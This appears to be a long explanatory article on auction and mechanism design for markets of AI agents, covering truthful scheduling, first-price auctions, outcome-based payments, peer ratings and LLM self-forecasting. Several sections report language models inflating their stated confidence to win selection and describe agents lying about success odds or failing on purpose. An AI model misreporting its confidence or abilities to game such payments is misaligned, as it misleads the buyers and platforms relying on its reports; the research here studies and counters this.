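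They could prove only that no such mechanism guarantees a makespan less than twice the best possible, but their argument shows how requiring truthfulness limits the mechanism. The payment an agent receives for a given set of tasks cannot depend on its own report, because the agent would then report whatever paid it most. Each agent in effect faces a fixed price list, and the mechanism must assign it its most profitable set.

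Suppose two agents each need one hour for each of four tasks, and the mechanism gives them two tasks each. The first agent then becomes almost instantaneous at its own two tasks and very slightly slower at the other two. Its current set is now more profitable relative to every other set, so the mechanism must leave it with the same two tasks. The second agent still works for two hours while the first sits idle, although moving one task to the first agent would finish everything in about one hour.

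Over two decades, researchers raised the proven minimum from 2 to 2.41, 2.61, 2.75 and 3, and then to a bound that grows with the square root of *n*. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács (2023) proved the full factor of *n* in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture*.

The proof uses tasks that only two agents can do in a reasonable time, so each task can be drawn as a line between two points that represent those agents. The aim is to find a star, in which one agent at the centre (the root) shares one task with each of the other *n* − 1 agents (the leaves). Each leaf needs about the same time *z* for its task, and the root initially needs no time for any of these tasks. If only the root's time for one task increased, the root would lose that task to the leaf at a certain time, called the task's threshold.

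The first half of the proof shows that, for any truthful mechanism with a bounded worst case, there is a star whose thresholds add up to almost (*n* − 1)*z*. Roughly, a mechanism can set a low threshold for one of two competing agents only by favouring the other, so it must favour some agent enough for that agent to serve as the root.

The second half deals with the possibility that a mechanism takes tasks away from the root when several change together, since a threshold only describes what happens when one task changes. Christodoulou and colleagues place many duplicate tasks between the root and each leaf. They prove that one can then choose a task for each leaf so that the root keeps all the chosen tasks, even when its times for them rise to just below their thresholds at once.

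The root is now busy for about (*n* − 1)*z*, while the leaves could have done the same tasks in parallel in time *z*. Adding a task of length *z* that only the root can do brings its total to about *nz*. The best makespan is still about *z*, because the root can do the extra task while the leaves do the rest. The proof allows the mechanism unlimited computing power, so the loss comes only from the truthfulness requirement.

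Random choices can improve a mechanism's worst case by at most a factor of two. *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling* (Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2026) proves that the worst case of a randomized mechanism with *n* agents is at least (*n* + 1)/2 times the best makespan. With ten agents that is 5.5, compared with 10 without randomness. The bound holds even if honesty only has to maximize an agent's average profit over the random choices. *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling* (Wang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) proves the same bound by a different method, and *Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling* (Li, 2026) gives a mechanism that attains it exactly for seven or more agents.

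Li's version of the star shows where the number comes from. If the root and a leaf are equally fast at their shared task, a rule based on that task alone has no basis for favoring either, so the root gets the task half the time. The root also has its own task of length one, so with half of the other *n* − 1 tasks it works for (*n* + 1)/2 on average. The hard part is proving that a truthful mechanism cannot do better by using information from the whole star.

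All these figures describe worst cases, in which each agent has a separate private time for every task. If the agents differ only in overall speed, a truthful mechanism can find the best schedule exactly, given enough computing time. Nisan and Ronen also showed that a buyer who can observe how long each task took can pay after the work is done, reimbursing the actual time and adding a bonus that is larger the sooner the whole job finishes. Honesty is then compatible with the best possible schedule, although computing it may take exponential time. This looks realistic for AI agents, since a platform that hosts them can log their running times.

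### First-price auctions

Instead of truthful payments, many real markets use first-price auctions, in which the winner trades at its own bid. An honest bid then earns no profit, so agents shade their bids to leave themselves a margin. If A knew that B would bid $50, it would bid $49, but it has to guess. Suppose it expects expensive rivals and bids $55 while B bids $52. B wins, and the work costs $20 more than if A had done it.

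Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026) study the losses from such mistakes in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*. In their auction, agents bid for the right to answer a user's prompt. The highest bidder pays its bid to the platform and collects a reward that depends on the quality of its answer. An agent's value for a prompt is its expected reward minus its expected cost, and an agent shades its bid when it bids less than this value. Trivedi and colleagues like the format because it is simple and does not require bidders to trust the platform's report of the second-highest bid.

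Shading does no harm if everyone shades alike. Suppose two agents have independent values, each equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $1, and each bids half its value. A bid of *b* beats the rival with probability 2*b*, so an agent with value *v* expects to earn 2*b*(*v* − *b*), which is largest at *b* = *v*/2. Neither agent can do better by bidding differently, and the agent with the higher value always wins. But when agents differ, a strong agent that expects weak competition may shade so much that a weaker agent with a lower value outbids it.

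The price of anarchy measures how much value can be lost in equilibrium, when every agent bids in its own best interest given how the others bid. It compares the average value created in equilibrium with the average value if the best agent always won. The price of anarchy is the lowest this ratio can be across all equilibria and distributions of values, so a higher number means less loss. For first-price auctions of a single item, it is 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%. If the agents' values are statistically independent, it rises to 1 − 1/*e*², or about 86.5%.

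The 63% guarantee follows from a bidding strategy available to every agent. An agent with value *v* can draw its bid at random between zero and 0.63*v*, from a suitable distribution that favors higher bids. If the highest rival bid is *p*, this earns the agent at least 0.63*v* − *p* on average. Its equilibrium strategy must earn at least as much. The platform collects at least *p* from the winner, so together the agents and the platform get at least 63% of the highest value, averaged over prompts.

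Trivedi and colleagues improve the guarantee for markets with what they call a competitive floor. Suppose at least two agents always value the prompt at a fraction *α* or more of the average highest value. Neither would let the other win for less than this floor, so the winning bid never falls below it. Since agents do not bid more than their value, the winner's value is also at least the floor. The market is therefore guaranteed all of the value up to the floor and 63% of the rest, for a total of (1 − 1/*e*) + *α*/*e*. When *α* is one half, the total is 82%.

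Real competition sometimes fails, and the guarantee is sensitive to this. If two agents reach 90% of the average highest value on only 90% of prompts, the bound falls back to 63%. The bound is 74% with four such agents and 84% with sixteen.

To see how actual markets might compare, they simulated auctions using 110 language models' answers to more than 30,000 test prompts. They calculated each model's value for a prompt by estimating its chance of success from its results on similar prompts, then subtracting a cost proportional to its size. Each bidder had access to its own value and the general type of prompt, but not its rivals' values. A solver then searched for approximate equilibria.

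With all 110 models bidding, the auction achieved 99.2% of the best possible value, and 98.8% when the solver was set to search for bad equilibria. The theoretical guarantee for this market was 79.9%. Always using the best single model achieved 78.1%, and a router that chose the best model for each of twenty prompt types achieved 89.4%. The comparison with the router somewhat favors the auction, because bidders had estimates for each prompt, while the router had only the prompt's type.

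Smaller groups show the effect of competition more clearly. Among four similar chat models, the winner shaded its bid by 12.3% on average, and the market lost 0.4% of the possible value in a bad equilibrium. When one strong general model faced three weaker, specialized ones, shading rose to 29.1% and the loss to 5.1%. A group with two general models and two weak ones lost only 0.8%, so a single credible rival prevented most of the loss. A platform can supply that rival by entering its own model and openly bidding that model's full value, which then acts as a reserve price.

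These losses are small enough to make first-price auctions a serious alternative to VCG, at least for single tasks with several capable bidders. But the simulation used an equilibrium solver to choose the bids, and language models may bid far less consistently. The results also cover only who gets the work. A first-price auction does not reveal bidders' true costs, so a buyer cannot treat the bids as honest cost reports when making later decisions.

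### What truthfulness assumes

The proofs that honest bidding is an agent's best strategy in second-price and VCG auctions depend on assumptions about the agent. The first is that it knows its costs. Suppose agent A believes a task will cost $30, but it really costs $60. If A bids $30 and is paid the next-lowest bid of $50, it loses $10. An operator with many tasks needs only an accurate estimate of the average cost, but a language-model agent may not know how many steps a task will take until it has tried.

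The proofs also hold only if an agent would learn nothing about its own cost from its rivals' bids. If all the agents are guessing at the difficulty of the same obscure bug, the winner is likely to be the one that underestimated it most. Ausubel and Milgrom point out that honest bidding is then no longer a dominant strategy. These payment rules also don't get agents to reveal other private facts, such as their probability of success.

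The agent must also have stable aims. Nisan and Ronen assume that every participant has well-defined preferences and acts rationally on them, and the proofs also assume that it wants to maximize payment minus cost. An agent that values winning for its own sake might bid $25 for work that costs $50, and one whose aims shift with the wording of its instructions has no fixed best strategy. Even for an agent that consistently seeks profit, a limited budget can make the best bid depend on what its rivals do, as Ausubel and Milgrom show for auctions of several items.

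Honest bidding is reliably the most profitable strategy only if each agent acts alone and under one identity. If agent B's bid sets agent A's payment, their operators could agree that B will bid high and then share the extra money. When a job requires a chain of agents, a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction pays each agent separately, so one operator can sometimes earn more by posing as several.

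Honest bidding pays only if the agent bears the consequences of its bid. Underbidding is a mistake for B only because it then has to spend $50 to earn $30. If B can abandon the task without penalty, it loses nothing by bidding $25, and the buyer is left with an unfinished task. An auction therefore needs a deposit, an enforceable contract or some other way to hold the operator to the bid, and an agent whose operator nobody can identify offers none of these.

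Finally, agents must affect one another only through the allocation of this task. Suppose B's operator expects to lose $25 of future business if A wins and gains a foothold with the buyer. B's best bid is then $25. It wins, receives $30, spends $50 and loses $20, which is better than losing $25. The auction has followed its rules and every agent has acted rationally, but the buyer has hired the agent with the higher costs.

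## What happens when an agent lies about its chance of success?

A second-price auction gets agents to reveal their costs, but the buyer also needs to know how likely each agent is to succeed. In *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty*, Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2002) looked for an auction that gets agents to reveal both their costs and their chances of success. In their example, a buyer values a task at $210 and three agents can attempt it. Each agent bears its cost whether or not it succeeds.

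| Agent | Cost | Success probability | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $30 | 0.5 | $75 |
| B | $100 | 1.0 | $110 |
| C | $60 | 0.9 | $129 |

C offers the largest expected gain (0.9 × $210 − $60 = $129), so the efficient allocation gives C the task. A is the cheapest agent but the least reliable.

### Why VCG payments fail

When only costs are private, the auctioneer can calculate the winner's VCG payment from the other agents' reports. When agents' chances of success are also private, the payment also depends on how likely the winner is to finish the task, which the auctioneer knows only from the winner's own report.

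If all three agents are honest, C gives the buyer an expected value of 0.9 × $210 = $189. Without C, the buyer would hire B for a gain of $110, so C receives $189 − $110 = $79. If C claims it is certain to succeed, it receives $210 − $110 = $100 for the same work under the same formula.

A can gain even more by lying. If it claims certainty, its expected gain appears to be $180, so it wins. It receives $210 − $129 = $81, spends $30 and keeps $51 whether or not it succeeds. The claim carries no penalty, so every agent claims certainty, and the auction compares only their costs. A wins, and the expected gain falls from $129 to $75.

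A still has a reason to lie if the winner is paid a fixed fee only for success. Suppose the fee is $100. A expects to earn 0.5 × $100 − $30 = $20 by winning, so it still claims to be certain of success. It doesn't have to pay for the value its failures destroy.

### Paying for results

Porter and colleagues replace the claimed probability in the VCG formula with the actual result. Let *V* be the task's value to the buyer, and let *W* be the largest expected gain available without the winner, according to the other agents' reports. The winner receives *V* − *W* if it succeeds and pays *W* if it fails. An agent with success probability *p* and cost *c* therefore expects to earn

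*p*(*V* − *W*) − (1 − *p*)*W* − *c* = (*pV* − *c*) − *W*.

The term in brackets on the right is the expected gain the agent actually creates. The formula doesn't include the agent's report, so the report affects only whether the agent wins. Winning is profitable when the agent's true expected gain exceeds *W*, and an honest report makes it win in exactly those cases. The argument is the same as for a second-price auction, because the agents in effect bid for the right to collect the task's full value, and the winner pays the second-highest bid.

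If everyone is honest, C wins and *W* is B's $110. C receives $100 if it succeeds and pays $110 if it fails, so it expects to earn 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $110 − $60 = $19. If A claims it is certain to succeed, it wins and *W* is C's $129. A receives $81 if it succeeds and pays $129 if it fails, so its expected result is 0.5 × $81 − 0.5 × $129 − $30, a loss of $54. Hiring A instead of C reduces the total expected gain by the same amount. A would also lose $54 on average if it sincerely believed that it could not fail.

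The winner's operator bears all the risk, because the buyer gains the same amount whether the winner succeeds or fails. If C wins and succeeds, the buyer gets $210 of value and pays $100, which leaves it $110 better off. If C fails, the buyer collects $110. If A lies and wins, the buyer ends up with $129 either way.

This also removes any profit from failing on purpose. C could save $60 by not trying, but it would give up $189 in expected payments. A saboteur that claimed it was certain to succeed and had no costs, then did nothing, would owe the buyer $129, which covers the lost task but not any further damage. Porter and colleagues leave malicious agents to future work.

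The rule also works for several independent tasks whose values add up, because the buyer can treat each one separately. But it doesn't reliably reveal the agents' chances of success. C could claim that it is certain to succeed and that its cost is $81. The expected gain would still be $129, and neither the winner nor the payments would change. A buyer deciding whether to arrange a backup therefore can't rely on the reported probability.

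### Tasks that are valuable only together

Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2008) prove in *Fault tolerant mechanism design* that the good properties cannot all hold when tasks are worth more together than separately. Suppose a buyer values a brochure at $3 if it is both translated and typeset, and at nothing otherwise. One agent can only translate and another can only typeset. Both always succeed, and neither has any costs. Because the brochure is worthless if either agent's work is missing, the outcome-based rule pays each agent $3, and the buyer pays $6 in total for a brochure worth $3.

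No other payment rule solves this. Suppose the translator's cost could be either $0 or $2. The brochure is worth producing in both cases, so an efficient mechanism must always hire the translator. A translator whose cost is $2 will participate voluntarily only if it is paid at least $2. A translator with no costs could claim a cost of $2, so the mechanism must pay it at least $2 for an honest report too. The same reasoning applies to the typesetter, so the buyer pays at least $4 in total.

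Therefore, with two or more agents and two or more tasks, no mechanism can always be truthful and efficient while guaranteeing voluntary participation and no loss for the buyer. This is because each agent can block the whole job, which is also why VCG overpaid the twenty specialists. The problem does not depend on unreliability, since both agents in the example always succeed. If the buyer accepts the risk of a loss, the outcome-based rule keeps the other three properties.

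### Tasks that must wait for other tasks

Porter and colleagues prove that the four properties are incompatible when one task cannot start until another is finished, even if the tasks' values simply add up.

Suppose a buyer values an analysis at $5, but someone must first collect the data, which has no value by itself. Agent M can collect the data for $2 and analyse it for $1. Agent N claims that it can collect the data for $1, but it would always fail. An agent that never gets to start a task doesn't bear its cost.

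If M is honest, the cheapest plan appears to be for N to collect the data and M to analyse it. N fails, so M never starts. The mechanism cannot then pay M anything, because an agent unable to do the analysis could copy M's report and be paid without doing any work. If that incapable agent reported honestly, the buyer would hire nobody and gain no value from which to pay it. The buyer also could not charge N to fund a payment, because N's claim might be true and voluntary participation protects honest agents from such charges.

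M can do better by lying. If it claims that collection would cost it nothing and analysis $4, the cheapest plan is for M to do both. Those could be M's real costs, so the mechanism must pay it at least $4. M actually spends $3, so it earns at least $1 by lying, whereas it would earn nothing or lose money by being honest.

M benefits from lying because doing so avoids reliance on N's false claim, and a truthful mechanism has to make honesty an agent's best choice even when other agents lie. If the tasks are also valuable only in combination, Porter and colleagues show that no mechanism can have the other three properties, even if the buyer is willing to accept losses.

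A mechanism can still offer the weaker guarantee that honesty is each agent's best strategy as long as all the others are honest. This holds whatever the agents' true costs and success probabilities are, so an agent doesn't need to guess those of the others. The mechanism does this by basing each payment on which tasks the agents actually complete, instead of on the other agents' claimed probabilities.

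In an example from the 2008 paper, a buyer values the delivery of a package at $20. Agent P owns the first leg of a two-leg route and a direct route that works 10% of the time. Agent Q owns the second leg. Each leg works half the time, and each attempt on a leg or the direct route costs $1. The two-leg route has an expected gain of $3.50, compared with $1 for the direct route, so the mechanism chooses the two legs. Q receives $18 if the package arrives and pays $2 if it doesn't, for an expected profit of $2.50.

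Q has to pay the $2 even if P loses the package before Q can do anything. If P's leg never works but P claims it works half the time, Q loses $2 on every delivery. Q would do better to claim its own leg never works, because the buyer would then use the direct route and Q would break even. One dishonest agent can therefore make lying worthwhile for an otherwise honest one. There is also no proof that agents will try their hardest in this setting, because an agent may avoid the cost of a later task by failing an early one on purpose.

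### Fines and deposits

Even in the single-task auction, the fines are large. C expects to earn $19, but one time in ten it pays a $110 fine on top of its $60 cost. For a single task, the fine equals the gain expected from the runner-up, so stronger competition makes it larger.

The rule also works only if the buyer can collect the fine. If A has no money and the buyer cannot find its operator, A can claim certainty and expect to earn 0.5 × $81 − $30 = $10.50. A $21 deposit, collected before the work starts, would cancel A's expected profit. But suppose a fourth agent, D, has no costs and a success probability of 0.6. Its expected gain is $126, slightly less than C's, so it shouldn't win. With a $21 deposit as the only penalty, D could claim certainty and expect to earn 0.6 × $81 − 0.4 × $21 = $40.20. The deposit would have to be $121.50 to cancel that profit. Only a deposit equal to the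 full fine of $129 deters every agent that is worse than C, and a small operator may not have that much money.

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes deposits that agents lose only for malice or negligence. These deposits wouldn't deter an agent from lying about its chance of success, because a single failure doesn't show whether it lied. The buyer therefore has to take the deposit after honest failures too.

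The buyer cannot simply abolish fines because, as Porter and colleagues point out, agents that have no costs and never have to pay do best by claiming they are certain to succeed. The buyer could instead add a fixed amount to every payment so that agents never lose money, but Porter and colleagues warn that this would make the payments unacceptably high.

Large fines also matter because the proofs assume that agents are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average profit. Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings (2015) prove in *Efficient Task Collaboration with Execution Uncertainty* that this assumption is essential, because outcome-based payments make honesty an equilibrium in every case only if each agent's valuation changes linearly with each success probability while the others stay fixed. A traveller who must catch a flight violates this condition, because a small chance of a missed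 ride matters more to them than its average cost. An operator running thousands of small tasks may come close to meeting the condition, but one that a single $170 loss would bankrupt probably won't, and it might stay out of the auction even if it has the best agent.

Fines can be much smaller if the buyer can verify what the work cost. Porter and colleagues propose reimbursing actual costs and giving every agent, including those without work, a small share of the total gain. With a 1% share, C gets its $60 back either way, plus $1.50 if it succeeds or minus $0.60 if it fails. With three agents, the buyer keeps 97% of the expected gain. Each agent's best strategy is then to be honest if the others are, even when tasks depend on one another.

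However, the reward for honesty shrinks too. If A claims it is certain to succeed and wins, the expected total gain falls from $129 to $75, so A's share falls by 54 cents, whereas the same lie cost A $54 under the original rule. Any outside benefit worth more than 54 cents, such as a foothold with a new customer, would now make the lie worthwhile. Reimbursement also gives agents little reason to limit spending, because an extra $10 of verified spending reduces an agent's share by only 10 cents. An operator that also owned the company supplying the computing power could profit from the waste.

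### Asking other agents

An agent's estimate of its own reliability can mislead a buyer even when the agent is honest, because the two may disagree about what counts as success. *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2009) uses the running example of a contractor that thinks its computer graphics are good enough for a feature film, while the film company doesn't. In the paper's mechanism, every agent rates every agent's chance of success, including its own. The mechanism then combines the ratings, for instance as a weighted average, into the success probability that the buyer uses.

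Letting agents rate each other's chance of success gives them a new reason to lie. Suppose a task is worth $1 and agents X and Y can attempt it at no cost. X rates its own chance at 0.6 and Y's at 1.0, while Y rates X's at 0.8 and its own at 0.6. The averages are 0.7 for X and 0.8 for Y, so Y should win. But if X rates Y at 0, Y's average drops to 0.3 and X wins. Under the outcome-based rule, *W* is what the buyer could expect without X or its ratings, which is 60 cents from Y's rating of itself. X therefore expects to earn 70 − 60 = 10 cents by underrating Y, instead of nothing if it is honest.

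Ramchurn and colleagues solve this by giving every agent a stake in the winner's success. If the winner succeeds, each losing agent receives the task's value minus the winner's reported cost. If the winner fails, each loser pays that cost. The winner bears its own cost and receives the task's full value if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The mechanism then reduces each agent's payment by an amount *B* that the agent's own report cannot affect. Every agent's expected profit is therefore the expected gain from the task minus *B*, so every agent wants the best one to win. If X understates Y's chance of success now, the task's chance of success falls from 0.8 to 0.7 and X loses 10 cents.

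*B* determines which agents will take part and how much the buyer pays. If all possible ratings lie between 0.6 and 0.8, the buyer can set *B* at 60 cents. X and Y then each receive 40 cents if the task succeeds and pay 60 cents if it fails, even though only one of them did the work. Honest agents don't expect to lose money, and the buyer pays an average of at most 40 cents in total. If ratings can be as low as 0.3, the buyer must lower *B* to 30 cents to keep every honest agent willing to take part. The buyer's total payments can then average $1 for work with an expected value of 80 cents. Ramchurn and colleagues suggest that a buyer might prefer to keep the higher *B* and let the weakest agents drop out.

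The mechanism assumes that the combined rating is the true success probability. The buyer may have to learn how much weight to give each rater, and agents can lose money while it does. The proof that honesty is a dominant strategy also assumes that each agent takes the other agents' ratings at face value when it calculates its own chances. Without that assumption, honesty is best only if the others are honest too. Zhao and colleagues add the condition that the formula combining the ratings must be linear in each rating when the others are fixed, as a weighted average is.

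The buyer also has to report results honestly, although it could collect fines by calling a good result a failure. Ramchurn and colleagues argue that buyers want to keep their contractors in business. This is plausible for regular buyers but not for a buyer that needs an agent only once. They acknowledge that the guarantees cover only a single auction. In repeated auctions, an agent could accept losses in early rounds to damage a competitor's reputation and profit from it later.

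Computation time limits the general version, in which many buyers and agents trade several tasks at once. With 20 buyers and 15 agents, the worst-case time to find the best allocation was 34 seconds for five tasks, 40 minutes for eight and three days for ten. The mechanism must then solve similar problems to calculate the payments.

### Audited scoring for language models

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests related payments on language models. Six agents each produce an answer, then report how confident they are that it is right. A platform selects the two agents that report the highest confidence and passes their answers on. Selection is worth one point to an agent, which gives it a reason to exaggerate.

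The Brier score is a common way to reward honest confidence. Here it is one minus the squared difference between the reported probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). An agent maximizes its expected score by reporting what it believes. But if it believes its answer has a 50% chance of being right and needs to report 60% to be selected, the exaggeration lowers its expected score by only 0.1² = 0.01, while being selected earns it a full point. The reward for being selected is the same however small the exaggeration, so an agent just below the cutoff can gain it with almost no loss in expected score.

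Audited pivot scoring first cancels the benefit of being selected. It then credits a selected agent for a right answer, subtracts the expected value of the answers it displaced, and adds the Brier score. The credit and the subtraction work much like the outcome-based payment of Porter and colleagues, and the Brier score makes agents reveal the probability they actually believe. In one test case, an agent believed its answer had a 16.5% chance of being right. Any report from 1% to 36% was equally good for it until the Brier score was added, which made 16.5% the only best report.

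The platform audits only a random sample of answers, including some it did not select, and chooses them without regard to the reported confidence. By default, it audits each answer with a probability of 30% and divides the resulting credits by 0.3, so that the average credit is the same as under full auditing. Zhou and colleagues prove that under this scheme an honest report is an agent's unique best choice, whatever the others report. The proof assumes that agents are risk-neutral and care only about the current round, and that the platform knows exactly how much selection is worth to them.

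The experiment used 200 web-search questions and two copies each of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When being selected earned a reward, the models' average confidence rose by 21.8 percentage points compared with a neutral request. Of the agents whose original confidence was too low for selection, 95.8% reported enough confidence to pass the cutoff. Adding a Brier score reduced the average increase to 7.0 points, but 51.6% still passed.

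These unaided models were not tested with audited pivot scoring. In that test, each model had a tool that listed the expected payoff of every report it could make, and then chose its report. With only the Brier score, 75.3% of the agents that should have missed the cutoff passed it, compared with 0.8% under audited pivot scoring. This shows that models mostly choose honesty when they can see that it has the highest expected payoff, but it does not show that they would work this out from the rules.

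A simpler rule did about as well. It cancels the benefit of selection and adds the Brier score, but leaves out the credit and the charge. It passed 2.1% of the agents that should have missed the cutoff. On 92.5% of questions, the final selection exactly matched the one that honest reports would have produced, compared with 85.5% for audited pivot scoring.

The extra payments help more when agents misjudge their payoffs. Zhou and colleagues replaced the models' choices with a program that picked the most profitable report, then added random errors to its payoff estimates. At the larger of two error levels, 18.6% of reports changed the selection under the simpler rule, compared with 11.2% under audited pivot scoring. The rate was lower under audited pivot scoring because an agent loses more points when its lie changes the selection. The smallest loss from such a lie averaged 0.65 points, compared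 with 0.34 under the simpler rule.

Both rules depend on the platform's estimate of what selection is worth. With exact estimates, the program's reports always produced the honest selection. With estimates off by 5%, they did so only 46.5% of the time under audited pivot scoring and about 15% under the simpler rule. An operator that gains something the platform cannot observe, such as publicity or access to data, could still profit by exaggerating.

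Infrequent audits make the payments more variable. At an audit rate of 10%, the platform multiplies each audited credit by ten. Before the charge for displacing others, an agent that is ranked first, is right and reports full confidence gets 20 points if it is audited and nothing otherwise. Compared with full auditing, the variance of payments was 15 times as high on the search questions and 30 times as high on a second test in which agents diagnosed database faults. The platform audited nobody in more than half of the rounds. With six agents, the default rate of 30% would still leave about 12% of rounds without an audit.

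The average reward for honesty is the same at every audit rate, but an operator that cannot absorb large swings in reward has the same reason to stay out of the auction as one facing large fines. Zhou and colleagues varied the audit rate but kept the agents' reports fixed, so it remains unknown whether language models would exaggerate more if they expected few audits.

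## What happens when agents misjudge their own ability?

A truthful mechanism gets an agent to report what it believes. If that belief is wrong, the auction can hire the wrong agent even though nobody lied. Ramchurn and colleagues criticize Porter and colleagues' outcome-based auction for assuming that agents can accurately measure their own chances of success.

Payments can deter an agent from lying about its ability because it knows the truth and could report it instead. An agent that sincerely overrates itself is already reporting its best estimate, so payments can't deter the error. Outcome-based fines cost its operator money, which gives the operator a reason to compare the agent's forecasts with its results, but buyers keep hiring the wrong agent until the operator does so.

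### The selection effect

Even when agents' errors average zero, an auction tends to pick an agent that overestimates itself. Suppose six agents each have a true success probability of 0.7 and the same cost. Each estimates its own chance with a random error of mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, so about two thirds of the estimates fall between 0.6 and 0.8. All six report honestly, and the auction picks the highest estimate. That estimate is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the true value, according to a table that Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The winning claim therefore averages about 0.83, but the winner succeeds only 70% of the time.

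The auction picks whichever of these agents is most overconfident about the task at hand, even though none of them is overconfident in general. If the task is worth $10 and an attempt costs $7.50, hiring the winner appears to gain about 80 cents but loses 50 cents on average, so the buyer should have hired nobody. More competition makes the problem worse, raising the winner's average claimed chance of success from 0.76 with two agents to 0.85 with ten.

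The effect doesn't depend on the agents being equally capable. The winner's estimate of its chance of success is at least as high as the best agent's estimate, and its true chance is no higher than the best agent's. The winner's overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best agent's error, which averages zero.

Accurate agents are at the greatest disadvantage. If one of the six is replaced by an agent that has a true chance of success of 0.75 and knows it exactly, the new agent is both the best and the best informed. But it wins only if all five others estimate their chances below 0.75. Each does so 69% of the time, so it wins just 16% of the auctions.

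An auction picks the best agent more often when the agents differ more in ability. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, give figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. If three agents have true chances of success of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, with the same errors as before, the best agent has the highest estimate 73% of the time, and the highest estimate overstates the winner's chance by 0.054 on average. That overstatement is more than twice the figure in the original paper, whose simulation contained a mistake. With chances of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the auction picks the best agent 92% of the time.

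Shared errors also weaken the selection effect. If a misleading task description makes all six agents overestimate by the same amount, picking the highest claim adds no further bias. But the shared error remains, and comparing the bids won't reveal it.

A buyer that knows how noisy the claims are can correct for the effect by moving each claim towards the average. In the first example, all the variation in claims is error, so the best estimate of the winner's chance is 0.7 whatever it claims. If the agents' true chances also varied with a standard deviation of 0.1, half the variance in claims would reflect real differences, and the buyer should read a claim of 0.83 as about 0.77. Ben-Haim points out that the buyer has to learn these distributions from somewhere, which is difficult in practice.

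### Six models forecast their own success

In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan tested whether language models can predict their own performance well enough to bid on tasks. They used 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software faults with tests that show whether a repair works. Before attempting a task, each of six models read the full problem statement and estimated its chance of solving the task in one attempt and the number of tokens it would use. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, and providers charge by the token. The models then attempted the tasks in an environment where they could run tests and revise their work.

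| Model | Stated success | Actual success | Forecast tokens | Tokens used | Simulated auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 | 28.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 | 29.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 | 5.3% |
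| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 | 21.6% |

The models were about equally good at the tasks but differed widely in confidence. Fradkin and Krishnan also compared each model's confidence estimates with a baseline that always predicts the model's average success rate. Only the two Claude models had a lower squared error than this baseline, by 6% and 2%. GPT-5-mini's error was 31% higher.

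They then simulated auctions in which a program turned each model's forecasts into a bid. The bid was the payment for success at which the model would expect to break even if it also had to pay $2 for a failure:

*bid* = (*token cost* + $2 × (1 − *p*)) / *p*,

where *p* is the stated success probability. A model won if its bid was below a reserve price drawn at random between $0 and $1. Leaving out the small token costs, Gemini's average claim gives a bid of about 15 cents, which is below 85% of possible reserve prices. GPT-5.2's average claim gives $1.16, which is above all of them. Both models actually solved 80.6% of the tasks, which corresponds to a bid of about 48 cents. Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%, so their different fortunes came from what they believed about themselves.

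The models did not bid against one another in this simulation, so these percentages show only how aggressively each one bid. In direct competition, Gemini would presumably have taken most of the work. It also earned the largest profit in the simulation, about 30 cents per task, so an operator looking only at earnings would have little reason to suspect a problem. Underconfidence also reduces earnings, because it keeps capable agents out of work. GPT-5.2 earned 0.6 cents per task but could have earned 38.5 cents if it had known exactly which tasks it could solve.

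### Forecasting costs

The token forecasts were worse than the success forecasts. On average, Gemini used about 31 times as many tokens as it predicted, and every model's average forecast was too low. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that all eight models it tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 similar tasks, also underestimated their token use. The correlation between forecast and actual use was at most 0.39.

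Better self-knowledge could fix only part of this problem, because the same model can use very different numbers of tokens on the same task. Bai and colleagues ran each model four times on each task. The longest run typically used about twice as many tokens as the shortest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Runs that used more tokens often involved viewing and editing the same files repeatedly, and using more tokens did not reliably produce a correct repair. Models also generally used more tokens on tasks that all of them failed than on tasks that all of them solved, perhaps because they cannot tell when to stop.

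An auction on price favors agents that underestimate their own costs, because the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low.

Buyers and platforms can still learn something from past spending. The models ranked much the same by token use on the tasks they all solved as on those they all failed, so a model that was expensive before will probably be expensive again. Fradkin and Krishnan suggest replacing the single bid with a schedule of the chance of success at each level of spending. This would suit agents that can do better with a larger budget, but they would have to make several good forecasts instead of one.

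### Calibration and telling tasks apart

An agent that gives itself an 80% chance on each of ten tasks and solves eight is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help a buyer decide which two tasks to give to someone else. A second agent might say 60% for the eight tasks it goes on to solve and 20% for the two it fails. These forecasts are poorly calibrated, but they perfectly separate the tasks it solves from the ones it fails. A buyer with enough past results can correct the second agent's forecasts, but correcting the first agent's identical forecasts would not show which tasks it will fail.

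Fradkin and Krishnan encountered this distinction when they tried to improve the models' forecasts by giving each model a "self-knowledge card" summarizing its results on the other tasks. The card listed the model's success rate, its average stated probability and how far it had underestimated its token use. If at least five other tasks came from the same software project, the card also gave the model's record on that project.

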